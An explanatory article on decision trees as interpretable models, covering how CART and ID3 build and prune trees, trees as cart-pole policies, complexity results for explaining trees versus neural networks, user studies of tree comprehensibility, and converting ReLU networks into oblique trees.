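# Decision trees as interpretable models: their transparency, and why they are harder to train well than neural networks

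## What is a decision tree, and how is one built from data?

A decision tree is a model that puts an input through a short series of tests and returns an output that depends only on the results. Researchers have built decision trees from data since the 1960s, for uses ranging from sorting patients by risk to predicting which borrowers will default. Much of their appeal is that a person can read them. Neural networks usually do better on hard tasks, but they are harder to read because their outputs come from calculations with thousands or billions of numbers.

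A standard teaching example uses 150 irises of three species, with four measurements for each flower. The tree in the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* tells most of them apart with two tests. If the petal is at most 2.45 cm long, the tree classifies the flower as *Iris setosa*. If the petal is longer, the tree tests its width and classifies the flower as *Iris versicolor* if the petal is at most 1.75 cm wide, and as *Iris virginica* if it is wider. For example, one flower in the data has a petal 4.5 cm long and 1.5 cm wide, so it goes on to the width test and is correctly classified as *versicolor*. The tree doesn't use the length or width of the sepals. It misclassifies six of the 150 flowers, or 4%.

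Each internal node of a tree holds a test, and each leaf holds an output. Every input starts at the node called the root. The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests on any path from the root to a leaf, so the iris tree has depth two. The size of a tree usually means its total number of nodes, including leaves, which is five for this tree.

The test at a node is also called a split, because it divides the inputs that reach the node into groups. Both iris splits are axis-aligned, meaning that each compares one feature with one threshold. On a plot of petal length against petal width, an axis-aligned split is a horizontal or vertical line, and a tree of such splits cuts the plot into rectangles. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold (for a borrower, say, half the income minus the debt), so its line can run at any angle. Where the true boundary between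 two classes is diagonal, an axis-aligned tree has to approximate it with a staircase of many small splits. Oblique trees are therefore often much smaller, as *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* reports, and more accurate when the problem needs a slanted boundary. They also take more work to build, because there are far more possible weighted sums than axis-aligned splits. A node with n examples and p features has on the order of n × p axis-aligned splits to compare, according to *HHCART* (2015), a paper on a faster way to find oblique splits.

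The iris example uses a classification tree, whose leaves hold classes. The leaves of a regression tree hold numbers, such as house prices, and each number is usually the average for the training examples in that leaf. Because each leaf holds a single number, the graph of a regression tree's predictions is made of flat steps.

In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, San Diego Medical Center followed 215 patients after a heart attack and recorded 19 variables for each. The statisticians Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone used these records to build a tree with only three tests that picked out patients likely to die within 30 days. According to the American Mathematical Society, it was more accurate than any other test known at the time, though 215 patients is not a large sample. TIBCO's *Characteristics of Classification Trees*, a page from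 a software vendor's manual, gives the thresholds. A patient counts as high risk if their systolic blood pressure stayed above 91 for the first 24 hours, they are older than 62.5 and they have sinus tachycardia (a fast but regular heartbeat). A 50-year-old with the same blood pressure counts as low risk without being checked for tachycardia.

### Growing a tree

The same four statisticians published their method in 1984 in the book *Classification and Regression Trees*, and both the method and its software go by the initials CART. It needs a measure of how mixed a group of examples is. The usual choice is the Gini impurity,

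1 − Σp²,

where p is the share of the group that belongs to a given class and the sum runs over the classes. It equals the chance that two random draws from the group, with the first put back before the second, give different classes. A group with only one class has impurity 0. Two classes in equal numbers give 0.5, the highest value possible with two classes.

CART then proceeds as follows.

1. Put all the training examples at the root.
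2. List the candidate splits. For every feature, and every value of it that occurs among the examples at the node, there is one candidate of the form "feature ≤ value".
3. For each candidate, work out the impurity of the two groups it would create, and average the two figures, weighted by the size of the groups.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest average and divide the examples accordingly.
5. Do the same with each new group, until every group holds a single class or the tree reaches a size limit. Each final group becomes a leaf and takes the class of its majority.

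Suppose a bank has records of ten borrowers, five of whom defaulted. The impurity at the root is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. One of the candidates is a test on income, with these results:

| Group | Defaulted | Repaid | Gini impurity | Share of borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Income at or below the threshold | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Income above the threshold | 1 | 5 | 0.278 | 0.6 |

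The weighted impurity after the split is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.278, or about 0.167, down from 0.5 at the root. A test on age might put three defaulters and two repayers in one group, and two defaulters and three repayers in the other. Both groups would have impurity 0.48, barely lower than the root's, so CART chooses the income test. The four low-income borrowers form a leaf. CART then repeats the search on the other six, and might choose a test on existing debt that separates the last defaulter from the rest.

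CART chooses splits by impurity, even though the bank cares about the number of wrong predictions, because two splits can make equally many errors when one is more useful. Breiman and his colleagues gave an example in which two splits each misclassify a quarter of the cases. The same thing can happen with eight borrowers, four of them defaulters. One split produces a group of three defaulters and one repayer, and a group of one defaulter and three repayers. Another puts two defaulters in one group, and the other two defaulters in a group with all four repayers. Each split misclassifies two borrowers, but the second produces a group that needs no further splitting. Its weighted impurity is also lower (0.333 against 0.375), so CART chooses it.

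Errors can also be weighted differently. Missing a heart patient in danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and Breiman's group weighted the two errors 8 to 3. Each leaf is then assigned the class with the lowest expected loss, which may not be the majority class.

CART uses greedy induction, which means that it takes the split that looks best at each node and never revises it, even if a different split would have allowed better ones further down. The other classic algorithms are greedy too. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, described ID3, which he had developed for a problem about chess endgames. ID3 uses entropy instead of Gini impurity. Entropy comes from information theory and measures the average number of bits needed to state the class of an example.

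Quinlan's example has 14 Saturday mornings, nine suitable for an unspecified activity and five not, which gives an entropy of 0.940 bits. Knowing the outlook (sunny, overcast or rain) lowers the entropy by 0.246 bits, compared with 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature. ID3 therefore puts outlook at the root, with one branch for each of its three values. Overcast mornings are all suitable, while the suitability of sunny mornings depends on humidity and that of rainy mornings on wind. The resulting tree has eight nodes and classifies all 14 mornings correctly. Quinlan noted that the method usually finds simple trees but cannot guarantee that no better one exists.

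ID3 handled only categorical features. Its successor, C4.5, also handles numerical features and converts the finished tree into if-then rules, according to *Decision Trees*, part of the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn. The library itself uses a version of CART. Its sample tree for the iris data starts by testing whether petal width is at most 0.80 cm, a different test from the one above. Both tests separate every *setosa* from the other two species, so they lower the impurity by the same amount and the choice between them is arbitrary.

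### Pruning and ensembles

A tree that grows until every leaf is pure will also fit the mistakes in its data. When Quinlan changed the class of one of his 14 mornings, the smallest tree that still agreed with every example grew from eight nodes to twelve. Stopping early is a poor remedy, because a split that achieves little may make a much better one possible below it. CART instead grows the full tree and then prunes it, replacing whole branches with single leaves. It chooses the pruned tree that minimises R + α × (number of leaves), where R measures the error on the training data and α is the penalty for each leaf. A higher α gives a smaller tree. To set α, Breiman's group recommended cross-validation, which divides the data into about ten parts and tests on each part the trees built from the others. Pruning is one kind of regularisation, which is anything in a model or its training that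 keeps it from fitting the accidents of the data.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several trees. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a random sample of the examples and considers a random subset of the features at each split, and the forest returns the trees' majority vote or average. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Ensembles usually predict better than a single tree, but their predictions no longer follow one path from input to output. From here on, "tree" means a single tree.

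### Neural networks, in outline

A tree applies one test at a time, and most inputs never reach most of its tests. A weighted sum instead uses every measurement for every patient. For the heart patients, it would multiply blood pressure, age and tachycardia each by a coefficient, add the results and compare the total with a cut-off. A neural network consists of layers of such sums. Each unit in a layer multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple curved or bent function.

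The usual way to set the weights is gradient descent. Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. For every weight, a program calculates how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times. Every weight can keep changing until training ends, whereas a greedy tree-building algorithm fixes the root before it considers any other node.

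### Trees that choose actions

So far, every training example has come with the right answer. In many control problems nobody can supply one, so the model has to learn from the consequences of its actions. This is called reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward. This cycle repeats until the episode ends. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, and its return is the total reward it collects in an episode.

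The running example will be cart-pole, a task that goes back to Barto, Sutton and Anderson in the early 1980s. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the agent has to keep it from falling by pushing the cart. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation for a common software version, sets out the rules. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. All four start at random values close to zero. The two actions are a push to the left and a push to the right, always with the same force. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed (200 in an older version). The maximum return is therefore 500 or 200.

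The policy here can be an ordinary classification tree with four features and two classes, "left" and "right". A simple candidate pushes right if the pole leans right, and otherwise pushes left. Improving it is harder, because if an episode ends after 40 steps, the return of 40 doesn't show which pushes were wrong.

Value functions help with this. The value V(s) of a state s under a given policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from s onwards if it follows that policy. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a, whatever the policy prescribes, and follows the policy afterwards. With R(s) for the reward in state s and P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and without the index for time,

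Q(s, a) = R(s) + Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. When the pole is upright and almost still, the Q-values of the two pushes are nearly equal, since the next push can make up for a bad one. When the pole leans far to the right and is still falling, a push to the right may save the episode and a push to the left will end it. The Q-values may then be hundreds of points apart.

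Cart-pole also shows that training can find a much worse tree than the best one that exists. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trained a tree to copy a neural network that had already learned the task. The resulting tree had one test and two leaves, and it earned the full return of 200. The paper also trained a tree with fitted Q iteration, an older method, without a network policy to copy. That tree's return was 104.3 after 200,000 practice episodes. This is a single baseline on an easy task, and the paper that reports it also introduced the rival method. But a three-node tree was enough for the task, so the failure was not due to limits on what trees can represent.

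On harder problems, too, models that people can read often perform worse, and the reason is disputed. Bastani and colleagues believe that neural networks do better because they are better regularised and so easier to train, not because they can represent more. If they are right, a better algorithm may be able to find good trees. Otherwise, part of the gap in performance comes from keeping the model small enough to read.

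## What can be read from a decision tree that cannot be read from a neural network?

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can look up its weights, just as they can look up the thresholds in a decision tree, but they can work out more from the thresholds.

Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people use "transparent" for three separate properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it by hand in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every part of it, including every input, has a plain meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about its results.

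Simulatability covers both following a single decision and reading the whole model. A tree with 1,024 leaves may need only ten tests for any one input, but reading the whole tree means going through 2,047 nodes. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured the two separately for policies. They rewrote each policy as plain step-by-step code, then used the time needed to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of following a decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. A large tree can still be quick to follow, but in a network the two efforts rise together because every output requires a pass through all the layers.

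The cart-pole tree with one test is easy on both counts. But Lipton argued that no type of model is inherently simulatable, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network. For this reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its standard trees.

Decomposability depends on the features as much as on the model. "Petal at most 2.45 cm long" means something to a botanist, but a test on the brightness of one pixel means very little to anyone, even in a small tree. Kohler and colleagues trained trees to play versions of Atari games that describe the objects on the screen instead of giving raw pixels. Oblique splits can also lack a clear meaning. Half the income minus the debt is a sensible quantity, but a weighted sum of 19 medical variables usually isn't.

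Anyone with the bank's ten records can check the tree's training by recomputing the impurity of each candidate split and confirming why CART put income before age. Nobody can give a comparable reason for one weight in a neural network, because the weight results from thousands of small adjustments. Lipton added that nobody could guarantee in advance that deep learning would work on a new problem. However, a person can understand exactly how CART built a tree and still not know whether a better one exists.

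### Reading answers off a tree

The iris tree has three leaves and therefore amounts to three rules, one for each species. Every possible flower falls under exactly one rule, so the list is complete.

For the flower with a petal 4.5 cm long and 1.5 cm wide, the path shows the conditions that led to the output and lets a reader work out the smallest change that would alter it. The thresholds are 2.45 cm for length and 1.75 cm for width, so the petal would have to be just over 0.25 cm wider to count as *virginica*, or 2.05 cm shorter to count as *setosa*.

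In a larger tree this takes a short calculation. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income (x1 = 1) or a guarantor (x2 = 1). A tree for "x1 or x2" tests x1 at the root and approves if x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it tests x2, approves if x2 = 1 and refuses if x2 = 0. For trees like this one, with yes-or-no features and no feature tested twice on a path, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, describe a method that works upwards from the leaves. Let m(u) be the smallest number of features that must change for the input to reach a different output from node u. At a leaf, m is 0 if the leaf's output differs from the current one, and infinite if it is the same. At any other node,

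m(u) = min(m(a), 1 + m(b)),

where a is the child to which the input goes and b is the other child. The value at the root is the answer.

Suppose an approved applicant has no steady income but has a guarantor (x1 = 0, x2 = 1). At the node for x2, the applicant's own branch ends in approval, giving infinity, and the other ends in refusal, giving 1 + 0, so m is 1. At the root, the branch for x1 = 1 leads only to approval, so m is again 1, which means that losing the guarantor would be enough for a refusal. The calculation visits each node once.

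Counting the approved applicants is just as simple. If all four combinations of x1 and x2 are equally common, the leaf for x1 = 1 covers half of the applicants and the other approving leaf covers a quarter, so the bank approves three quarters of them.

### The same questions about a network

Barceló and colleagues compared types of model by working out how the number of computing steps needed to answer each question of this kind grows with the size of the model. One question is about sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of the input's feature values that fixes the output, whatever values the other features take. For the applicant with a guarantor, x2 = 1 is a sufficient reason for approval. The table gives their results for models with yes-or-no features and two possible outputs.

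| Question | Decision tree | One weighted sum | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of features whose change would alter the output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these features fixed, how many inputs get a positive output? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

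"Polynomial" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, so a computer can usually find the answer even for a large model. No known algorithm solves every case of the other problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none can.

The complexity classes for networks differ because the problems are hard in different ways. A single run of the network can check whether a proposed change to the input changes the output, but finding the smallest such change may mean searching an enormous number of combinations, since 30 yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion inputs. This is typical of NP-complete problems. Checking a proposed sufficient reason is coNP-complete. One counterexample is enough to refute it, but confirming it may mean ruling out every possible counterexample. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete,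 as it involves searching through candidate sets that each need their own coNP-complete check. Counting the solutions, rather than just determining whether one exists, is #P-complete, and researchers believe that it is harder still.

Networks are hard to analyse in this way because they can compute any logical formula. The usual unit computes relu(z) = max(0, z). With one input x that is 0 or 1, relu(1 − x) is "not x". With n such inputs, relu(x1 + … + xn − (n − 1)) is 1 if all of them are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is "and". A network can combine these units into any formula, so a general method for counting the inputs that a network accepts would also count the solutions of any formula. In a tree, the leaves sort the inputs into separate groups, so a program can count the accepted inputs by going through the leaves.

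The tree's advantage comes partly from measuring the difficulty of a question relative to the size of the model. For example, a rule might approve an application when an odd number of 30 features are present. Changing any feature reverses the decision, so every path has to test all 30, and the tree needs more than a billion leaves. A small network can compute the same rule. Questions about the tree are easy relative to its size, but the tree is too large for that to be useful.

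Barceló and colleagues pointed out that their results depend on the choice of questions and concern the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to analyse than the table suggests. They did not claim to have captured what people mean by interpretability. Their results also do not rank trees above single weighted sums, for which finding smallest sufficient reasons is easier than for trees but counting is harder.

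Some questions about a whole model are easier to answer than questions about one decision. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) looked for the smallest set of features that determines the output for every input. Finding this set takes polynomial time for a tree, although finding the smallest sufficient reason for a single input is NP-complete. A bank can therefore check efficiently whether its tree's decisions ever depend on an applicant's sex. Finding a node that tests for sex would not prove that they do, because the two branches below it might give the same outputs.

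Networks are closer to trees on this kind of question if a guarantee for a fixed dataset is enough. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) considered sets of features that preserve a model's output with a required average probability, calculated from a dataset. They proved that a program can find such a set, with no superfluous features, in polynomial time for any model, including a network. The guarantee does not cover inputs unlike those in the dataset.

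### Paths with unnecessary conditions

The conditions on a path always guarantee the output, but some of them may be unnecessary. For the applicant with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, having a guarantor (x2 = 1) is enough for approval, but the path is "no steady income, and a guarantor". Someone who reads this path as a reason could conclude that the lack of a steady income helped. Testing x2 first would fix this case but create the same problem for an applicant with a steady income and no guarantor.

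Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that for some functions, every decision tree has a path with more conditions than are needed to explain its output. One example is the rule "x1 or x2 or … or xm". Whichever feature the tree tests first, a value of 1 settles the output and a value of 0 leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. The tree therefore tests the last feature only after all the others have turned out to be 0. The path on which the last feature is 1 has m conditions, although the last condition alone is enough to make the output positive.

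The heart-attack tree has the same fault. It classifies patients as high risk if their blood pressure falls to 91 or below, and otherwise tests age and then tachycardia. A 70-year-old with tachycardia whose pressure stayed above 91 is also classified as high risk, and the path to that result includes all three conditions. Age and tachycardia are enough, since low pressure would have led to the same result, but a doctor reading the path might conclude that the healthier blood pressure contributed to the risk. Izza and colleagues examined this tree among others from textbooks and articles, and found that two of its four paths contain an unnecessary condition.

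They also trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. With Interpretable AI, a program designed to produce readable trees, they limited the depth to six. On average, 32.1% of the paths in those trees had at least one unnecessary feature. With ITI, an older program whose trees were often deeper, the figure was 46.9%. In four published trees that the programs OSDT and GOSDT had optimised for both accuracy and small size, between 55% and 75% of the paths had at least one unnecessary feature, though four trees are too few for a general estimate. Some of the deepest ITI trees were much worse. In a tree about thyroid disease, five or six features were enough to determine the prediction for one path of length 40.

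A program can remove the unnecessary conditions by dropping one feature at a time:

1. Start with all the features on the path.
2. Drop one and let it take any value.
3. Search the tree for a path to a different output that the input could now follow.
4. If there is one, put the feature back. If there is none, leave it out.
5. Repeat for each remaining feature.

For the applicant with a guarantor, the only path to refusal requires x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. Dropping x1 still rules out that path because x2 is 1, so x1 stays out. If x2 is dropped as well, refusal becomes possible, so x2 goes back. For the Interpretable AI trees, this took Izza and colleagues 0.06 seconds per tree on average, compared with 70 seconds to train one.

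The resulting set contains no unnecessary feature, but dropping features in a different order might have produced a smaller set. To guarantee the smallest set, a program has to find the fewest features that block every path to a different output, and a large tree may have very many combinations to check. This is the question in the table that is NP-complete even for trees.

Short reasons are harder to find when exceptions are allowed. A probabilistic sufficient reason only has to preserve the output with a stated probability, such as 90%, so it can be shorter. But fixing one more feature can now lower the probability. If nothing is known about an applicant, the chance of approval is 3/4. Once the bank knows that x1 = 0, it drops to 1/2, even though x1 = 0 is true of the applicant whose approval needs explaining. Dropping features one at a time is therefore no longer reliable. *On Computing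 Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that no polynomial-time method can find even a reason without superfluous features in every tree, unless all NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time (P = NP). Finding an approximate answer is also hard. According to *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023), it is NP-hard to distinguish trees with a very small and very reliable reason from trees in which even a mildly reliable one needs almost all the features.

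Izza and colleagues concluded that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. This is a fair objection to treating a printed path as the reason for a decision. It is a weaker objection to trees as a type of model, because a redundant path is still correct and a program can shorten it almost instantly. For a neural network, even checking a single proposed reason for an output is coNP-complete.

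### Correcting a faulty rule

A person who finds a bad rule in a tree also knows where to change it. Changing a leaf's output affects only the inputs that reach that leaf. Moving a threshold affects only the inputs that reach that node and fall between the old and new values. If the bank raised the income threshold at the root of its tree, it could list every past applicant who would now take the other branch.

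Most weights in a network contribute to the outputs for many unrelated inputs, so training it further on corrected examples may also change its behaviour elsewhere. Engineers can test for such side effects, but a network has no leaves to show in advance which inputs a change can affect.

Recognizing that a rule is wrong is often harder than finding it in the tree. Lipton described a model, reported by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Those patients had died less often in the data because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Using the model to decide who needed treatment would have taken that care away from them. If a tree had learned the same pattern as a test for asthma, a doctor could have found the test and overruled it, but someone without medical knowledge might have seen nothing wrong with it.

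An edit can also miss part of the problem. The tree may test for asthma in several branches, each of which needs correcting. It may also test for something correlated with asthma, such as a particular medicine, and removing the asthma tests would leave that test in place. The nodes below an edited test also keep the thresholds that CART chose for the patients who originally reached them, and those thresholds may not suit the patients who reach them after the edit.

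### Looking inside a network

Researchers can also study a network through its internal representations, the patterns of numbers that its units produce for different inputs. They might find a unit that is active whenever a photograph contains a wheel, then change its output and see whether the network stops recognising cars. This is better evidence of how the network works than a list of weights.

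A finding about what a unit in a neural network detects is still a different kind of evidence from a rule in a tree. A tree that tests whether a petal is at most 2.45 cm long applies that test in the same way to every flower. The claim that a unit detects wheels is a hypothesis, which researchers have checked only on the photographs they used. The unit may also respond to round windows, or other units may detect wheels when this one fails. A successful experiment shows that the unit matters in the cases tested, but not what happens in other cases.

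Lipton classed visualisations of learned representations as post-hoc explanations, which can be useful without showing exactly how a model works. Izza and colleagues noted that methods that only compare a network's inputs with its outputs can give wrong explanations. For example, a method may report that some features are enough for an output when another input with the same features gets a different output.

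A neural network's internal representations have an advantage over a tree's rules when the inputs mean little by themselves. A tree that classifies photographs from raw pixels has exact rules about the brightness of individual points, but a person may learn nothing from them about what is in the picture. A network unit that usually responds to wheels can be more informative, even if nobody can say precisely when it will fail.

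## When does a decision tree stop being understandable?

A program can search a tree with thousands of leaves almost instantly, but people make mistakes with much smaller trees. How large a tree they can manage depends on what they want to find out from it.

### Experiments with people

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about small trees. The 52 who answered every question were 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds, using familiar features such as feathers and milk. Four kinds of question had right and wrong answers.

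| Task | Correct answers | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Say which features must change, must stay the same or don't matter if the animal is to get a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Find the unusual property of a few members of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

In the last task, participants had to name the property that set one group apart from another. For example, a tree might send most birds to one leaf and the flightless ones to another. Experts got 89% of these questions right and students 64%, even though no tree had more than 11 leaves. A doctor checking a tree for a rule like the one about asthma and pneumonia faces a similar task, but isn't told that there is anything to find.

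Piltaver and colleagues also varied the shape of the trees and the depth of the questions, meaning the depth of the deepest leaf a reader has to reach to find the answer. In the classification task, participants took significantly longer to answer deeper questions in 13 of 18 comparisons but did not make more errors. Extra leaves also slowed them down, but made little difference when the answer was close to the root. Participants were slower and less accurate when they checked a negated statement, and this effect was larger than that of any change to the tree.

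The participants all had a background in computing and needed only elementary biology, so people with less experience, or those working on a less familiar subject, might do worse. Piltaver and colleagues warned against applying their results to large trees.

An earlier experiment by Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), compared trees with decision tables and rules. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the results favoured decision tables in which every case matches exactly one row. In a study by Allahyari and Lavesson from the same year, 50 students compared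 pairs of models and found trees easier to understand than rules. But these were opinions, and people may prefer a format without using it more accurately.

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave each of 15 participants three policies for cart-pole: a decision tree, a decision list (a tree in which one branch of every test ends in a leaf) and a simplified neural network. Participants worked out which action each policy would choose in five states, then rated how usable and interpretable it was. They finished significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both significantly higher. The comparison used ratings and completion times, so it doesn't show whether people predicted the tree's actions more accurately.

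The network in this experiment was also much simpler than a real one. Silva and colleagues restricted its weights to two possible values and removed the nonlinear functions between its layers to spare the participants tedious arithmetic. Without those functions, a network computes only weighted sums of its inputs. The participants saw the full network afterwards and said they would have given up on it. The real difference in effort is therefore probably larger than the one measured, although the evidence is limited to 15 people and one easy control problem.

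These experiments show that people can use small trees, but not that people can supervise them. None tested whether people could find a mistake in a tree, or whether reading a tree helped them rely on it only when it was right.

### Measuring size instead

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so most researchers report a tree's size and treat smaller trees as more interpretable. But there are several ways to measure size, and the choice of measure can change which of two trees counts as smaller.

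Suppose a bank has two trees for loan applications. The first puts every applicant through three tests and has eight leaves. The second is a chain of five tests, each of which can end the process, so it has six leaves. The average number of tests per applicant in the second tree depends on who applies. It is 1.94 if half the applicants who reach each test stop there, and 3.33 if every leaf receives the same number of applicants.

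| | Leaves | Depth | Average path if half stop at each test of the chain | Average path if all leaves are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests for everyone | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chain of five tests | 6 | 5 | 1.94 | 3.33 |

The chain has fewer leaves but is deeper. Which tree has the shorter average path depends on the applicants, even though the trees stay the same.

In the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, the number of leaves was the simple measure that best matched how hard people found a tree to understand. The average difficulty ratings for 11 trees had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes and 0.57 with depth. Participants also compared two trees with nine leaves each, one of depth two and the other of depth four, and on average found them almost equally hard to understand.

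Piltaver and colleagues also proposed a measure that adds up the number of branches at each test on the way to a leaf, then averages the totals over the training examples. For trees with two branches at every test, this is twice the average path length. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.94. With only 11 trees, the difference between 0.94 and 0.97 is too small to show which measure is better. The number of leaves is a reasonable guide to the effort of reading a whole small tree, while path length is closer to the effort of following one decision.

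The computer scientist Alex Freitas raised a different objection in 2014, that a larger tree may be clearer than a smaller one if its tests mean more to the reader. For example, a loan applicant might learn more from a ten-leaf tree that tests income and debt than from a four-leaf tree that tests an unexplained credit score.

The survey gives this objection some indirect support. Participants compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that the second tree was much more comprehensible. On average, they favored a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10 by 1.92, and meaningful names for features and classes over meaningless ones by 1.54, so removing the names hurt comprehensibility almost as much as adding six leaves. The largest difference, 2.31, was between a tree drawn as a diagram and the same tree printed as plain text. Participants did not compare a large tree that had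 clear names with a small one that didn't, which would have directly tested Freitas's claim.

Researchers who work on policies still use size to judge interpretability. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and removed branches while checking the return. In cart-pole, this reduced the tree to six leaves. They measured interpretability by the number of leaves, but one of their steps merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which lowers the count without changing any decision. The count therefore partly reflects how tidily a tree is written. Ringer and Tokic acknowledged Freitas's objection and called for studies with people to find out which measures match human understanding.

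Leaf counts also don't work for comparing a tree with a neural network, which has no leaves. Kohler and colleagues' two measures, computing time and size in bytes, apply to both. They found that the comparison only made sense after they rewrote the policies as plain code, because ordinary software for networks hides much of the arithmetic inside fast bulk operations. Before the rewriting, policies of the same type got almost the same score however many parameters they had. Afterwards, trees took less computing time than networks, but a network could be smaller in bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

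Kohler and colleagues treated agreement with earlier user studies as evidence that their measures work, but they did not test the measures on people. Their method works the same way on trees and networks, and it takes little enough computation that they could apply it to tens of thousands of policies. But it doesn't account for what the features mean. A processor compares a patient's age with a threshold as fast as it compares a pixel's brightness with one, so Freitas's objection applies to computing time as much as to the number of leaves.

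### Writing a neural network as a tree

Any network whose hidden units all use relu can be rewritten as an oblique tree that always produces the same output. *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks* (Orfanos, 2023) proves this and gives a procedure for the conversion. The procedure relies on the fact that a relu unit returns its weighted sum unchanged when the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are active, meaning that their sums are positive, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the inputs.

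Take a small network that decides on loans from an applicant's income I and debt D, both in tens of thousands of dollars. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = relu(I − D)

h₂ = relu(D − 2)

The first measures how far income exceeds debt, and the second how far debt exceeds $20,000. The network then computes

score = h₁ − 2h₂ − 1

and approves the loan if the score is positive.

The root of the tree tests whether the first unit is active, meaning I − D is greater than 0. Both branches then test whether the second unit is active, meaning D − 2 is greater than 0. This gives four paths, one for each combination of active and inactive units. Each path replaces every active unit with its weighted sum and every inactive unit with 0.

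| Is I − D > 0? | Is D − 2 > 0? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | −1 |
| No | Yes | 3 − 2D |
| Yes | No | I − D − 1 |
| Yes | Yes | I − 3D + 3 |

The last test on each path is whether the score is positive. This gives a tree with seven tests and eight leaves. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and a debt of $30,000 has I = 5 and D = 3. In the network, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the score is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 and the bank refuses the loan. In the tree, the applicant follows the path in the last row, where the score is also 5 − 9 + 3 = −1.

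Some of these tests are unnecessary. The score in the first row is always negative, and so is the score in the second, because D is greater than 2 there. Every applicant whose income is no higher than their debt is refused, so one leaf can replace that branch. The remaining tree has four tests and five leaves, and a person can read it without much trouble.

The same substitution applies when the network has more layers. A second-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs. Once a path has determined which first-layer units are active, this sum is also a weighted sum of the original inputs. The tree therefore contains many tests for the same second-layer unit, with different coefficients on each path.

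A decision tree converted from a neural network with n hidden units can have 2ⁿ paths before the final test. Ten units allow 1,024 paths, and 30 allow more than a billion. Each test may also involve all the input features. The resulting tree has exact rules, and each input follows a single path, but nobody could read it.

Many of these paths may be impossible because no input could satisfy all their conditions at once. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that adds a test only if some inputs can take each of its branches. The paper reports that this makes the number of nodes grow polynomially with the width of the network's widest hidden layer, instead of exponentially as in earlier constructions.

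The reduction can be large when a network has few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit's test draws a straight line across the plane, and each possible path corresponds to a region between the lines. Ten lines divide the plane into at most 56 regions, compared with 1,024 combinations of active and inactive units. Thirty lines produce at most 466 regions, compared with about a billion combinations. The reduction shrinks as the number of inputs rises, and with 30 inputs, 30 units can produce every combination.

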